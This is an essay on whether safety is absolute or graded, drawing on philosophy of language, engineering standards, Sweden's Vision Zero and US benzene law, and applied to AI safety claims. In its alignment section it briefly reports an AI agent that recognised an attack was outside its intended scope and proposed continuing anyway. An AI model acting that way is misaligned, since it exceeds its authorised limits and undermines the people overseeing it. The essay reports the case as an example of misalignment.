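# Is safety all-or-nothing or a matter of degree? Absolute terms, graded risk and safety claims about AI

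## The question and the concepts it needs

An AI model is a computer program that has learned from data to produce text, images or decisions. The sentence "this AI model is safe" can be read in at least three ways. It can mean that the model cannot cause harm at all, that it could cause harm but the risk is low enough to accept, or that it is less likely to do damage than the model it replaces or the person who used to do the job. A model can be safe in one of these senses but not in another. The least harmful model on the market may still carry a risk that nobody should accept, and a model with an acceptable risk can still hurt someone without making its developer's claim false in the second sense.

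Engineers had the same trouble with the word "safe" before AI developers did. All three readings appear in ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide by two international standards bodies for people who write technical standards. ISO/IEC says the general public often misunderstands "safe" to mean protected from every hazard, and it defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk. It also lets assessors judge a product's risk by comparing the product with similar ones. It advises avoiding the word where possible and writing "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet", which buyers may read as a promise that nothing can go wrong.

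### Three questions that people run together

Two people who disagree about whether a model is safe may really disagree about the word, about the property it names, or about what the developer ought to publish. That gives three questions:

1. What does the word "safe" mean?
2. Does the property itself come in degrees, so that one system can have more of it than another?
3. What form should a safety claim take? (A safety claim is a statement that a given system will not cause a given harm, or will do so only with a stated probability.)

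An answer to one of these need not settle the others, as pregnancy shows. A patient is either pregnant or not, but a doctor cannot always tell which, so the doctor reports a degree of certainty. The US CDC's *How To Be Reasonably Certain that a Patient Is Not Pregnant* gives clinicians six criteria to check before starting a patient on a contraceptive, such as being within seven days of the start of a normal period. A patient who has no symptoms of pregnancy and meets any one of the six is very probably not pregnant. The criteria have a negative predictive value of 99% to 100%, meaning that at least 99 of every 100 patients who pass this check are not pregnant.

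How sure the clinician must be also depends on the consequences of being wrong. For most contraceptives, the CDC allows the patient to start even when the clinician is unsure whether she is pregnant, with a follow-up test two to four weeks later. For an intrauterine device, the clinician should wait for reasonable certainty, because a pregnancy with the device in place is more likely to end in miscarriage or premature delivery. Pregnancy is all-or-nothing in both cases, but the clinician needs stronger evidence to rule it out before placing an intrauterine device.

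A yes-or-no question can also be about something that comes in degrees, such as whether a child's height is above the minimum for a fairground ride. And a word can name an end point of something that varies smoothly, as "full" does for the amount of water in a glass.

A developer can publish a probability of harm without conceding that safety is a matter of degree. The number might describe the system, as when a model gives a dangerous answer to one request in ten thousand. Or it might describe the developer's uncertainty, as the 99% does in the pregnancy case. The model would then either have a hidden flaw that will lead to disaster or not have one, and nobody would know which.

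### Words with an end point and words without

An absolute term is a word that, read strictly, applies only when something is wholly absent or complete. A surface is flat only if it has no bumps, and a theatre is empty only if nobody is in it. Relative terms, such as "tall" and "bumpy", have no such end point, because a road can always be bumpier. The philosopher Peter Unger, who drew the distinction in 1971, concluded that strictly speaking hardly anything is flat.

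The standard of an adjective is the point on its scale that a thing must reach before the word applies. The standard for "tall" can drop to fit the things being compared, while the standard for "empty" stays fixed. Burnett's *A Pragmatic Solution to the Paradox of Absolute Adjectives* describes a test that shows this difference. If there are two containers on a table, neither of them especially tall, someone asked for "the tall one" will pass the taller of the two. But if both containers are about half full, one slightly less so than the other, asking for "the empty one" makes no sense.

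Burnett also gives the example of a large theatre with two people in it. Someone complaining about the turnout on opening night can call it empty, but someone about to fumigate the building can't. Whether an absolute term applies can therefore depend on the speaker's purpose, but only close to the end of the scale. Much of the dispute over "safe" concerns whether the word has this flexibility, and how much.

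Grammar alone won't decide the matter. A gradable adjective is one that allows comparison and degree words, as in "taller" or "very tall". "Safe" is gradable, since people talk of safer cars and very safe neighbourhoods. "Pregnant" and "hexagonal" normally are not, though a hearer can take "more pregnant" to mean further along. Being gradable doesn't make "safe" a relative term, because absolute adjectives such as "empty" and "flat" also have comparatives. Linguists disagree about how to explain this. Kennedy, in *Vagueness and Grammar*, treats absolute adjectives as a class of gradable ones. Burnett thinks that their basic meaning is yes-or-no, like that of "prime", and that the degrees come from our habit of speaking loosely.

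The linguists also use "absolute" somewhat more broadly than Unger does. Burnett counts "wet" and "bent" as absolute because the slightest amount is enough for them to apply, whereas on Unger's distinction they would be relative terms, like "bumpy".

### Risk, uncertainty and safety cases

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists five common technical meanings of "risk": an unwanted event that may happen, the cause of such an event, its probability, its probability multiplied by its severity, and the situation of deciding with known probabilities. Safety engineering usually uses the ISO/IEC definition, which combines the probability of a harm with its severity. A loose stair carpet is a hazard, meaning a potential source of harm. The risk depends on how likely someone is to trip on it and how badly they would be hurt.

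Many analysts multiply the probability of harm by its severity. By this measure, a one-in-a-hundred chance of killing one person is equal to a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing ten, because each amounts to 0.01 expected deaths. ISO/IEC refers only to a "combination" of the two, which also allows for the view that ten deaths at once are more than ten times as bad as one.

Severity matters a lot for AI because some of the feared harms are improbable but enormous. ISO/IEC is not quite consistent about such harms. Its formal definition of safety, freedom from intolerable risk, covers them, because a severe enough harm can make even a small probability intolerable. Its informal gloss describes "safe" as protected from recognized hazards that are likely to cause harm. Read literally, that description excludes unlikely catastrophes and any hazard that nobody has recognized yet.

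Uncertainty is a lack of knowledge that nobody can turn into a reliable probability. A forecaster who can only put the chance of rain somewhere between 10% and 40% is partly uncertain in this sense. In everyday speech, uncertainty depends on what a person knows, while risk depends on the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a walker who doesn't know whether grass snakes are poisonous. The walker is uncertain but runs no risk of poisoning, because grass snakes have no poison. Strictly, only idealized dice and coins have fully known probabilities, so nearly every real decision involves some uncertainty. In practice, though, engineers can treat a machine part's failure rate as known if the part has a long, well-documented record of use, whereas for a new type of part they have only experts' estimates. A newly trained AI model looks more like the new part, since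 it has no such record.

A safety case is a document in which the people responsible for a system argue, step by step and with evidence, that it is safe enough for a stated use. For example, a safety case for a balcony might start from the claim that twenty guests can safely stand on it, and support that claim with an engineer's load calculation, a recent inspection of the beams for rot, and a way to keep more than twenty people from using it at once. Safety cases for advanced AI models have the same structure. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), they run from a top-level goal down to the evidence for each part of it.

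### Safety is not the same as alignment

An AI system is aligned if its goals and conduct fit what some person or group intends or values. People disagree about whose intentions or values count and how close the fit has to be. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines alignment in terms of intended behaviour, goals and values, and notes that the current emphasis tends to be on behaviour. A system can behave as intended without sharing anyone's values, and a translation app needs to do no more than that. Shared values matter more for an agent that acts for its owner for weeks without instructions.

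Safety concerns harm, and a system can cause harm even when it does exactly what its makers intended. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, gives the example of a self-driving car. Its makers want it to get into the right lane before a turn. A separate safety requirement is that the car must not cross a lane boundary if doing so would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to brake, accelerate or corner harder than a set limit. The car could do what its makers want every time and still violate this requirement. Khlaaf thinks that AI developers who equate safety with a system's meeting its intent excuse themselves from asking whom that intent might hurt.

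An obedient system will obey even a user who wants to do damage. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that aligned, generally intelligent AI agents would create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse. They think many current alignment techniques plausibly increase this risk.

Conversely, a misaligned system may do no harm, perhaps because it is too weak. A model that would delete its user's files if it could, but has no access to them, is misaligned but harmless for now. Some working definitions allow for this by counting unauthorized or deceptive behaviour as misalignment whether or not it causes damage. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, gives an example from a hacking incident involving OpenAI and the company Hugging Face, which the evaluation group METR investigated. One AI agent noted that the attack was "outside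 intended scope" but suggested continuing, since the task was impossible otherwise and its peers were doing the same. By the agent's own description, this was misalignment, regardless of any damage it caused.

In a broader usage, any system that produces bad enough outcomes counts as misaligned, which nearly removes the distinction between safety and alignment. Großmann has a good objection to this usage. If people may reconstruct the intention after the event, they can call almost any harm "unintended", and "misaligned" becomes a label for whatever went wrong instead of something one could test for. So they have to fix the target in advance.

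The three questions about "safe" also apply to "aligned". People call a model aligned as though the answer were simply yes or no. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, an essay on the confusions around the word, says that no AI system has ever been perfectly aligned and that the real question is "how aligned is aligned enough?", which nobody can answer yet.

"AI safety" is also the name of a research field, and researchers dispute its scope. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) identifies three conceptions in circulation: work to reduce any harm from AI, work on catastrophic harm from future systems, and a branch of safety engineering that uses that discipline's methods. It favours the broadest, which includes research into biased or privacy-breaching systems as much as research into human extinction. A safety claim therefore has to name the harm it covers, because a developer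 who calls a model safe may be thinking only of catastrophes and not of whether the model discriminates.

Even definitions of safety as a property of a system involve such choices. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines AI safety as a system's property of avoiding unintended harmful outcomes "despite uncertainties in inputs, goals, training data, or deployment conditions". The word "unintended" excludes the harms that Khlaaf worries about most, which come from the intent itself. Because the property must hold despite these uncertainties, a system needs more than a low accident rate to count as safe.

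### Four views, and where they part

Four views of safety compete in what follows from all this:

- On the limit view, "safe" means free of danger, a state that a system can approach but not reach.
- On the threshold view, "safe" means free of the dangers that count for the purpose at hand, much as a theatre with two spectators can be empty for a reviewer.
- On the degree view, safety is a quantity, and developers should report it as an amount of risk.
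- On the robustness view, a system is safe only if harm stays avoided even when the risk estimate is wrong or circumstances change somewhat.

The views differ on four points, one of which is how people use the word "safe". If people who know that bridges occasionally collapse still call a bridge safe, that favours the threshold view, unless they are only speaking loosely.

Another question is what happens when alignment narrowly fails. If a small error in an AI's values could lead to the loss of nearly everything, then a high degree of alignment might provide very little safety. Someone who thinks of alignment as graded will naturally expect a small error to make the results only slightly worse.

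The views also differ on proof. No run of good behaviour, however long, rules out a failure on the next occasion, so a claim that some harm is impossible needs a proof. If a proof is available, absolute safety may be achievable for that one harm. Developers will often have to settle for less than certainty where theorems show that no general method of proof exists.

The degree view also depends on measurement, because it needs a number backed by evidence. If no feasible amount of testing can distinguish a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-thousand risk, a developer who publishes the smaller figure is guessing, and the case for protection that doesn't depend on the figure gets stronger.

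## The view that safety is a limit that can be approached but not reached

Peter Unger's argument that some ordinary words name limits was part of a case that people know almost nothing, and it didn't concern safety. Unger made that case first in a 1971 paper, "A Defense of Skepticism", and then at greater length in a 1975 book, *Ignorance*. The key word in the argument is "certain". Unger didn't want "certain" to look like an oddity, so the argument starts with plain physical words such as "flat" and "straight" and then places "certain" in the same family.

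### Unger's argument from absolute terms

The evidence comes from paraphrase, as Stoutenburg explains in *Unger's Argument from Absolute Terms*. A speaker can reword "this surface is very flat" as "this surface is very nearly flat" and mean much the same thing, but can't reword "very bumpy" as "very nearly bumpy", because a surface that is nearly bumpy isn't bumpy.

Unger thought the contrast between "flat" and "bumpy" was clearest in comparisons. On his analysis, "This road is not as flat as that one" means "either that road is flat and this one isn't, or this road is not as close to being flat". In either case, at most one of the two roads is flat. But two roads can both be bumpy even when one is bumpier than the other.

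Unger argues that "flat" means having no bumps or curves at all, so nothing can be flatter than a flat surface. On this view, flatness has no degrees, and people who say "very flat" or "flatter" are talking about how close a surface is to being flat.

Stoutenburg's desk has no obvious bumps, but its top has small nicks and, seen from the side, a slight curve. Strictly speaking, the desk isn't flat, and much the same is true of almost any surface. People rarely notice that they are wrong to call such surfaces flat, because the mistake makes no practical difference to them. Hauptli (2013), in *Lecture Supplement on Peter Unger's "A Defense of Skepticism"*, describes someone who believes that a region of space is a vacuum when it contains a trace of gas. The belief is false, but it need never conflict with anything the person experiences.

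Unger likewise takes "certain" to mean "not at all doubtful", so a person who is certain of something can't be more certain of anything else. Batty (2008), in *Unger, "A Defense of Skepticism"*, a handout for a philosophy course, uses the example of automobiles. Most people would say they are certain that automobiles exist, but if they doubt anything even slightly less, such as their own existence, then by Unger's standard they are only close to certain about automobiles.

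Unger argues that knowing something requires being certain of it, since sentences like "He really knows it is raining, but he isn't certain of it" sound contradictory. If he is right, and people are certain of hardly anything, then they know hardly anything. This argument depends on people's lack of confidence and is compatible with their having excellent evidence.

This last link is the weakest. Stoutenburg, who is sympathetic to Unger, points out that Unger offers little support for it beyond how such sentences sound. He adds that a sentence can sound absurd without contradicting itself. "It is raining, but I do not believe that it is" sounds absurd, but both halves could be true. Unger had abandoned the whole absolutist view by 1984, though Stoutenburg finds the arguments that replaced it less compelling.

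### The same argument for "safe"

"Safe" doesn't appear among the examples that Stoutenburg and Hauptli take from Unger. Nor is it in the practice list that Batty gives students, which includes pairs such as "wet" and "dry", "crooked" and "straight", and "empty" and "full". So the following argument is an extension of Unger's and shouldn't be attributed to Unger:

1. A thing is safe only if it is not at all dangerous.
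2. Every real system is at least slightly dangerous.
3. Therefore no real system is safe, and systems differ only in how close to safe they come.

The way people talk gives the first premise some support. "The bridge is safe, but crossing it is slightly dangerous" sounds as wrong as Unger's sentence about the rain. "Dangerous" also behaves like "bumpy", since a very dangerous road is not a nearly dangerous road. "Safe" fits the pattern of "flat" less well, because "a very nearly safe car" sounds like criticism, unlike "a very safe car".

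That misfit doesn't refute the premise. Unger admitted that the paraphrase test misses some absolute terms, those that get their strictness from another absolute term. For example, Unger held that nobody can be happy that something is so without being certain of it, yet "very happy" doesn't mean "very nearly happy". "Safe" could be such a term, if calling something safe implies that it is certain to do no harm.

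A bigger worry is that the sentence about the bridge may sound wrong for a different reason. People who call a bridge safe are usually telling their listeners not to worry, so it would be odd for them to then mention a danger, even if "safe" only meant "safe enough". Stoutenburg defends Unger by arguing that critics need an alternative explanation at least as plausible as Unger's, not just a possible one. That may be hard to find for "flat", but for "safe" the rival explanation looks about as good as Unger's, so the first premise remains in doubt.

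The second premise is a factual claim. It is very plausible for danger in general, since no inspector can rule out every flaw in a bridge's steel, but less plausible for specific harms. A paper map can't electrocute its reader, so even on the limit view it is safe in that respect. On this view, an AI developer who announces that "our model is safe" is saying something false, however careful the testing was, but one who says that the model can't delete a user's files, because it has no access to them, may be saying something true.

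### Absolute and relative safety in engineering

The Swedish philosopher of risk Sven Ove Hansson reaches a similar view from engineering practice. He writes in *Safety Engineering* that people often use "safety" in everyday language to mean absolute safety, the certainty that no accident or other harm will occur. Engineers can approach that ideal but never fully attain it. They can achieve only relative safety, meaning that harm is unlikely but still possible. Regulations and technical standards set different levels of relative safety, most of them high, and ambitious industries such as aviation keep trying to raise theirs.

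Absolute safety is out of reach partly because engineers can be wrong about their own calculations. Even when they have a good estimate of how often a part will fail, they can't be certain it is correct.

Hansson's position is milder than the one modelled on Unger's. Hansson thinks the absolute and relative concepts of safety are both useful, provided that people keep them apart. An engineer who calls a boiler safe in the relative sense can therefore be telling the truth. A strict follower of Unger would have to call the statement false, though perhaps close enough to the truth for practical purposes.

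According to Hansson, the ambiguity is a common cause of misunderstanding between experts and the public. Suppose an engineer tells the residents of a valley that the dam above them is safe, meaning that its yearly chance of failure is below the legal maximum. The residents think the engineer means that the dam can't fail. When it springs a leak, they conclude that the engineer lied, while the engineer thinks they don't understand probability. The ISO/IEC advice about safety helmets is meant to prevent the same confusion among shoppers.

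### Can a goal nobody can reach guide action?

If engineers can never attain absolute safety, it isn't obvious why they should aim at it. Sweden has in effect been testing such an aim since 1997, when its parliament adopted Vision Zero, a policy whose long-term goal is that nobody should die or be seriously injured in road traffic. The Swedish Transport Administration's *This is Vision Zero* presents this goal as an ethical standpoint and says that rail, shipping and aviation already take it for granted that accidents should kill nobody.

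Before Vision Zero, accident investigators traced up to 95% of crashes to road users' behaviour, and authorities concentrated on educating road users. Under Vision Zero, the people who build roads and vehicles must assume that drivers will make mistakes and design the system so that those mistakes don't kill anyone. Drivers must still obey the rules, but the designers bear ultimate responsibility.

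Swedish road authorities, for example, have built many more roundabouts. Roundabouts tend to produce more collisions than traffic lights, but at lower speeds, so fewer people die. The authorities also put barriers down the middle of three-lane roads to prevent head-on crashes, and this cut deaths by around 80%. Carmakers added seat-belt reminders. In a study of 3,000 Swedish drivers, 82.3% wore a belt in cars without a reminder and 98.9% in cars with one.

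The roundabouts also show that Vision Zero is less absolute than its name suggests, because the policy accepts extra collisions to prevent deaths. Its target of zero applies only to deaths and serious injuries, and people disagree about whether even that is attainable.

Critics of Vision Zero usually call it irrational, as Rosencrantz, Edvardsson and Hansson (2007) report in *Vision Zero*. They reason that a goal can't help people choose their means if no means will achieve it, an argument Edvardsson Björnberg (2008) examines in *Utopian Goals*. Some critics also object on psychological grounds. Long (2012) argued that "zero harm" goals in mining and construction prime workers for failure, because people who always fall short grow cynical and stop trying.

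Edvardsson and Hansson (2005), in *When is a goal rational?*, instead judge a goal by whether it helps to bring about the state it describes. They list four properties that matter, each of which a goal can have to a greater or lesser degree: precision, evaluability, approachability and the power to motivate. Attainability isn't on the list. A goal can be approachable even if nobody will ever fully achieve it, and political movements have pursued freedom and equality as goals of this kind for centuries.

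The goal of zero road deaths meets most of the criteria on this list. The direction and the remaining distance are clear, officials can count the deaths, and a new barrier or roundabout brings the total closer to zero. The goal has no deadline, so Sweden sets interim targets. The current one is at most 133 deaths in 2030, according to Trafikverket's *Kort sammanfattning av Analysrapporten 2024* (2025).

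The evidence on motivation is mixed. Psychologists have found that harder goals generally make people try harder, unless the goal is so remote that they give up. The road safety researcher Rune Elvik compared Norwegian counties in the 1980s and found that those with highly ambitious numerical targets reduced accident rates the most. This supports ambitious targets, but not specifically a target of zero.

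A goal of zero injuries does have one advantage over a small positive number, which is that no employee can think it allows for their own injury. Emmit Nelson, who chaired a task force on accidents for the American construction industry, imagined a company with 100 employees that had five serious injuries last year and sets a goal of two for this year. On the first working day of January, all 100 employees could think that the goal allows for their own injury.

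Cost is a harder problem for Vision Zero. Elvik warned in 1999 that eliminating one cause of death might be so expensive that too little money was left for controlling others, and more people died overall. Defenders reply that such calculations depend on a dubious conversion of lost income into lost lives. That criticism is fair, but money spent on preventing the last few road deaths still can't be spent on hospitals. An unreachable goal provides a direction but no stopping point, so anyone who adopts one needs another way to decide how much safety is worth paying for.

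### What happened to road deaths in Sweden

In 1997, 541 people died on Swedish roads. In 2025, 203 did, the lowest number since the end of the Second World War, according to the official statistics in Trafikanalys' *Vägtrafikskador 2025* (2026). Relative to population, deaths fell by 71% between 2000 and 2025, to 1.9 per 100,000 inhabitants. Another 1,529 people suffered severe injuries in 2025, so the country is still a long way from its goal.

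A small part of the fall comes from a change in how deaths are counted. Since 2010 the statistics have systematically excluded suicides. Trafikverket counted 21 suicides in 2024, and adding them to that year's 213 accidental deaths gives 234, still well under half the 1997 figure.

Sweden made almost no net progress in reducing road deaths between 2020 and 2025. It had 204 deaths in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, and 203 in 2025. In between, the number rose as high as 229, in 2023, according to Trafikanalys' *Vägtrafikskador 2024* (2025). To meet the 2030 target, Sweden would have to cut deaths by about a third in five years.

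It is also hard to say how much of the long decline is due to Vision Zero. Cars and emergency medicine would have improved without it, and road deaths have fallen outside Sweden too. The European Commission's *EU road deaths drop by 3% in 2025* reports a 3% fall across the Union, compared with 5% in Sweden. Norway adopted a similar vision in 2000, but its road deaths rose from 87 in 2024 to 111 in 2025, according to preliminary figures in MojaNorwegia's *It hasn't been this bad in years. Tragic accident statistics for 2025* (2026). One bad year in a small country doesn't show much. Trafikverket concedes in *How dreams can become reality*, an anniversary book that celebrates the policy, that nobody knows exactly how many lives it has saved.

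Supporters are more confident. *The Vision Zero Handbook* (Edvardsson Björnberg, Hansson and colleagues, 2023) responds to the charge that the approach is unrealistic by saying that it has repeatedly reduced deaths where people applied it systematically. The book isn't a neutral source, since one of its editors, Claes Tingvall, helped to create the policy. The Swedish figures support a weaker claim, which is enough to answer the charge of irrationality. A country can spend almost three decades pursuing a goal it may never reach, and get much closer to it, without the collapse in motivation that critics predicted.

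The same editors end their preface by saying that safety "is achievable". Hansson, who is one of them, also wrote that engineers can never fully attain safety. The two statements are consistent if the preface means relative safety, or only safety from death and serious injury. But readers have to work that out for themselves, which shows how easily even a specialist can slip between the two senses.

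The Swedish county of Gotland, a Baltic island, had no road deaths in 2025, so for that year it met the part of the goal that concerns deaths. But its roads were still dangerous. Its death rate per inhabitant over the past ten years was the fourth highest of any Swedish county. A county with so few inhabitants can have a year without deaths partly by luck, so a count of zero is weak evidence that the danger has gone.

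### Ordinary use

The philosopher Shane Andre objected to Unger's argument in 1982 by appealing to ordinary usage. People normally say that table tops, floors and ceilings are flat, and that everyone is certain the sun will rise tomorrow. If a word's meaning comes from its use, these statements are true and Unger has misdescribed the words. The same objection applies to "safe". People call bridges, playgrounds and vaccines safe every day, and they don't seem to be making a mistake each time.

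Stoutenburg answers that people often say things they know to be false because the falsehood is useful. For example, a teacher draws a lopsided figure on the board and calls it a square, or a friend promises to be there "in a minute" and arrives later, as everyone expected. If regular use alone made such statements true, some lopsided figures would be squares and two minutes would sometimes be one minute.

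Stoutenburg adds that people withdraw their claims under pressure. Someone who is sure that their car is parked behind the house will become less sure when a friend mentions that it could have been towed, and will think they shouldn't have been so sure before. This suggests that ordinary speakers hold themselves to a strict standard once reminded of it.

These examples weaken Andre's objection by showing that use alone doesn't settle meaning, but they don't show that "safe" works like "square". The teacher would readily admit that the figure isn't really a square. But a parent who has called a playground safe, and then hears that a child once broke an arm on a similar slide, may well reply that the playground is still safe. If most people respond like the parent, the comparison with "square" fails. The philosophers Fred Dretske and David Lewis would side with the parent, since they hold that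 a word like "flat" excludes only the bumps that matter in the circumstances.

Someone who thinks that everyday claims of safety are false also needs to explain why people are right to rely on them. Unger explained reliance on claims to knowledge by saying that people are often close enough to knowing for practical purposes. Stoutenburg finds this incomplete because many claims to knowledge, such as a person's claim to know that there is a freckle on their shoulder, have no practical purpose that would determine how close is close enough. This problem mostly doesn't arise for "safe", because people who ask whether something is safe are nearly always deciding whether to use it, cross it or let their children near it.

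On this view, how close is close enough depends on what is at stake. In Stoutenburg's example, a person is usually close enough to knowing where their car is, but not when they need the car to stop an emergency from becoming a disaster. Similarly, a ladder might be close enough to safe for changing a light bulb but not for carrying a child out of a burning house.

### The bridge and the minefield

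If nothing is safe, then "this bridge is safe" and "this minefield is safe" are both false, and the word "safe" can't help a traveller choose between them. That would be odd, since people use the word mainly to help each other avoid getting hurt.

A defender of the limit view can reply that the bridge is much closer to safe than the minefield, even if neither is safe, just as a billiard table is closer to flat than a ploughed field, so the traveller can still choose correctly. Developers could also make useful claims of this form, such as that a new AI model is closer to safe than the one it replaces.

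The reply works when there are two things to compare, but it is less help to someone deciding whether to cross a single bridge. A bridge that killed one in every thousand people who used it would be far closer to safe than a minefield, but it would still be too dangerous to use. The traveller needs to know whether the bridge is close enough to safe, and that requires a standard somewhere short of the limit. Once the defender supplies one, they will give the same advice about which bridges to cross as someone who thinks "safe" meant "safe enough" all along. The two would still disagree about whether an engineer who called the bridge safe had told the truth.

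"Closer to safe" also needs a measure of closeness. Suppose someone sprains an ankle on one bridge every week, while another bridge injures nobody in a normal year but has a tiny chance of collapsing under a crowd of commuters. Neither bridge is completely free of danger, and the definition doesn't settle which is closer. Flatness raises a milder form of the same problem, since a surface with one tall bump and a surface with a hundred low ones fall short of flat in different ways. To rank the bridges, the defender has to decide how to weigh a small chance of many deaths against weekly sprained ankles.

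## The view that "safe" means safe enough for the purpose

On the threshold view, the meaning of "safe" already includes the standard that the traveller at the bridge needs. The best-known argument for treating absolute words this way is David Lewis's reply to Unger, in which Lewis accepts nearly everything Unger says about the word "flat".

### Lewis on changing the standard

Lewis (1979), in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, compares a conversation to a baseball game. In baseball, the score at each moment determines which moves are correct, so a batter may walk to first base after four balls but not after three. A conversation also has something like a score, which includes what the speakers take for granted and how precisely they are speaking. A batter who walks after three balls has broken the rules, but the score of a conversation tends to adjust to whatever people say. If someone says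 "even George could win" and nobody objects, the speakers then take for granted that George is not a favourite.

The standard of precision shifts in the same way. "France is hexagonal" is true enough for a rough sketch but not for a map-maker. If someone says "Italy is boot-shaped" and nobody objects, the standard drops and the remark about France becomes acceptable too. The standard rises, and the remark about France stops being acceptable, if someone denies that Italy is boot-shaped and points out how it differs from a boot.

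Suppose you say that the pavement is flat. Unger gets you to agree that your desk is flatter. Nothing can be flatter than a flat thing, so you have to admit that the pavement isn't flat, and Unger can then make the same argument about your desk. Lewis agrees that "flat" is absolute, in the sense that nothing is flatter than a flat thing at any one standard of precision. But he thinks the standard changed during the argument. At the original standard, the bumps in the pavement were too small to count, so the pavement was flat and the desk wasn't flatter. Calling the desk flatter means counting those bumps, which raises the standard. Your earlier statement was still true enough when you made it, just as "it is morning", said at nine, doesn't conflict with "it is afternoon", said at three.

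Lewis also noticed that standards rise more easily than they fall. When people have been speaking precisely and someone says something loose, the others may let it pass, but it still sounds slightly wrong. Raising the standard seems commendable even when it interferes with the speakers' purpose. Lewis says he doesn't know why raising standards is easier, but he thinks this asymmetry explains why the sceptic seems to have the last word. He sees no reason to be impressed by that, because a change in standards can be hard to reverse even if it brings no one closer to the truth.

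With safety there is at least a plausible explanation. Someone who names a hazard loses nothing if it never happens, but people who agree to ignore it will be blamed if it does.

### Is a relative limit still a limit?

Fred Dretske proposed a similar account in 1981, calling words such as "flat" and "empty" "relationally absolute". A thing is empty if it contains none of the things that count, and flat if it has no bumps of the kind that count for that sort of surface. To a firm that wants to store furniture, a warehouse with dust on the floor is empty, but one with a forgotten wardrobe isn't. "Empty" is still absolute, because the number of wardrobes has to be zero. The threshold view treats "safe" the same way, so a thing is safe if it has none of the dangers that count.

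Stoutenburg objects that a limit relative to a standard is no longer a limit. If a mirror is flatter than a road, Unger's paraphrase implies that at most one of them is flat, whatever kinds of surface they are. Dretske wants to call both flat, each by the standard for its kind, so he can't claim to be using Unger's absolute term. Stoutenburg thinks the same argument defeats Lewis.

The objection is that nobody can accept Unger's evidence and reject his conclusion. It works better against Dretske than against Lewis, because Dretske has to explain how two flat things can differ in flatness, and Lewis never says that they can. By a road-builder's standard, the mirror and the road are both flat and neither is flatter, while by an optician's standard, the mirror is flatter and the road isn't flat. Unger's paraphrase is correct by each standard, so it gives no reason to prefer Unger to Lewis.

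Stoutenburg could still say that the strictest standard gives the real meaning and that everything else is loose talk, like saying "it's three o'clock" at 3:03. Ludlow (2008) rejects this assumption in *Cheap Contextualism*. He thinks the meanings people share are thin, and speakers sharpen them to suit the conversation. "Absolutely flat" is then one of several ways to sharpen "flat", and is no more the core meaning than the others. One convincing example he gives is "now", which can refer to an instant or, as in "the universe is expanding now", to a vast stretch of time. "Hexagonal" is harder for him to explain, because geometry provides a strict definition that most speakers would defer to.

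The threshold view fits "safe" more easily than "flat". A passenger can say that two airlines are both safe and that one is safer, without seeming to retract either claim. Stoutenburg's argument depends on comparisons where this isn't possible.

### When a critic names a remote hazard

Suppose an engineer tells some walkers that a footbridge is safe, and a critic asks what would happen if a meteorite hit it. On Lewis's account, the critic has raised the standard for calling the bridge safe, and the engineer's statement was acceptable by the earlier standard. But someone who overlooked a serious hazard could give the same defence.

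Two of Lewis's examples show the problem. In one, a politician facing a scandal says he must either destroy the evidence or claim that he acted to stop Communism, and asks what else he can do. Lewis replies that he could put the public interest first for once. In the other, someone says they can't be wrong about the cat in front of them, and a sceptic replies that a demon might be deceiving them. Both replies work by raising a possibility that the first speaker had been ignoring. Most people will think the politician should have considered the possibility and the person looking at the cat needn't have, but Lewis's rule doesn't explain the difference.

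The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State opened in July 1940. That November, a wind of about 40 miles an hour set the deck twisting until it collapsed. The designers had allowed for the steady push of much stronger winds, but not for this kind of motion. If someone had called the bridge safe in August, in a conversation where nobody had thought of twisting, the statement would plainly have been false. But if only the hazards the speakers had in mind counted, it would have been true. The speakers' purpose can determine which harms count but not which causes, because people on a bridge don't want to fall, whatever the cause.

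This suggests testing whether a hazard bears on anything the listeners have to decide. If it doesn't, naming it is a trick. For example, a meteorite is about as likely to hit the path through the valley as the footbridge, so mentioning it doesn't help the walkers choose a route. A hazard was wrongly ignored if it was likely or severe enough that knowing about it would have changed the listeners' choice. Applying the test requires an estimate of how remote the hazard is, so an engineer or an AI developer can't dismiss a critic just by calling the hazard remote. The test gives no clear answer for a very severe hazard whose probability nobody can estimate.

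People can also argue about a standard by pointing to cases they agree on. Ludlow gives the example of baseball fans who disagree about what makes a great player. Ted Williams and Ty Cobb never played on a championship team, yet everyone counts them as great, so a definition that requires championships must be wrong. Likewise, a definition of "safe bridge" that includes the Tacoma Narrows Bridge must be wrong, even if the bridge's designers would have accepted that definition.

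### Acceptable risk in law and standards

The American scientist William Lowrance gave the classic statement of the threshold view in his 1976 book *Of Acceptable Risk*. He wrote that a thing is safe if its risks are judged to be acceptable. He distinguished measuring a risk from judging whether it is acceptable, two tasks that people tend to confuse. Scientists do the measuring, but the judgment depends on values, on which they have no special authority.

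Taken literally, Lowrance's definition implies that asbestos was safe for as long as people were content with it and became unsafe when they changed their minds. The ISO/IEC definition, freedom from intolerable risk, avoids this odd result. The guide ties tolerable risk to what society accepts in a given context, but the actual risk has to be below that level. Asbestos was never safe under this definition, because it was killing far more people than anyone had knowingly accepted.

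In 1980, the U.S. Supreme Court had to interpret "safe" in a law about workplaces. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the limit for airborne benzene, which causes leukaemia, from 10 parts per million to 1. OSHA's policy was that no level of exposure to a carcinogen is safe unless industry proves otherwise. It therefore set the limit at the lowest level feasible for industry, without first showing that the old limit left workers in significant danger.

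The Court struck down the new limit. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote in the lead opinion that "safe" doesn't mean risk-free, since few people would call driving a car or breathing city air unsafe. OSHA had to show that long-term exposure at the old limit more likely than not posed a "significant" risk. Stevens wrote that if a drink of chlorinated water has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a fatal cancer, the risk clearly isn't significant, but if regularly inhaling petrol vapour that is 2% benzene has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being fatal, a reasonable person might well think it is. The Court left OSHA to draw the line between these figures. It didn't require an exact calculation, and it allowed OSHA to err on the side of protecting workers too much.

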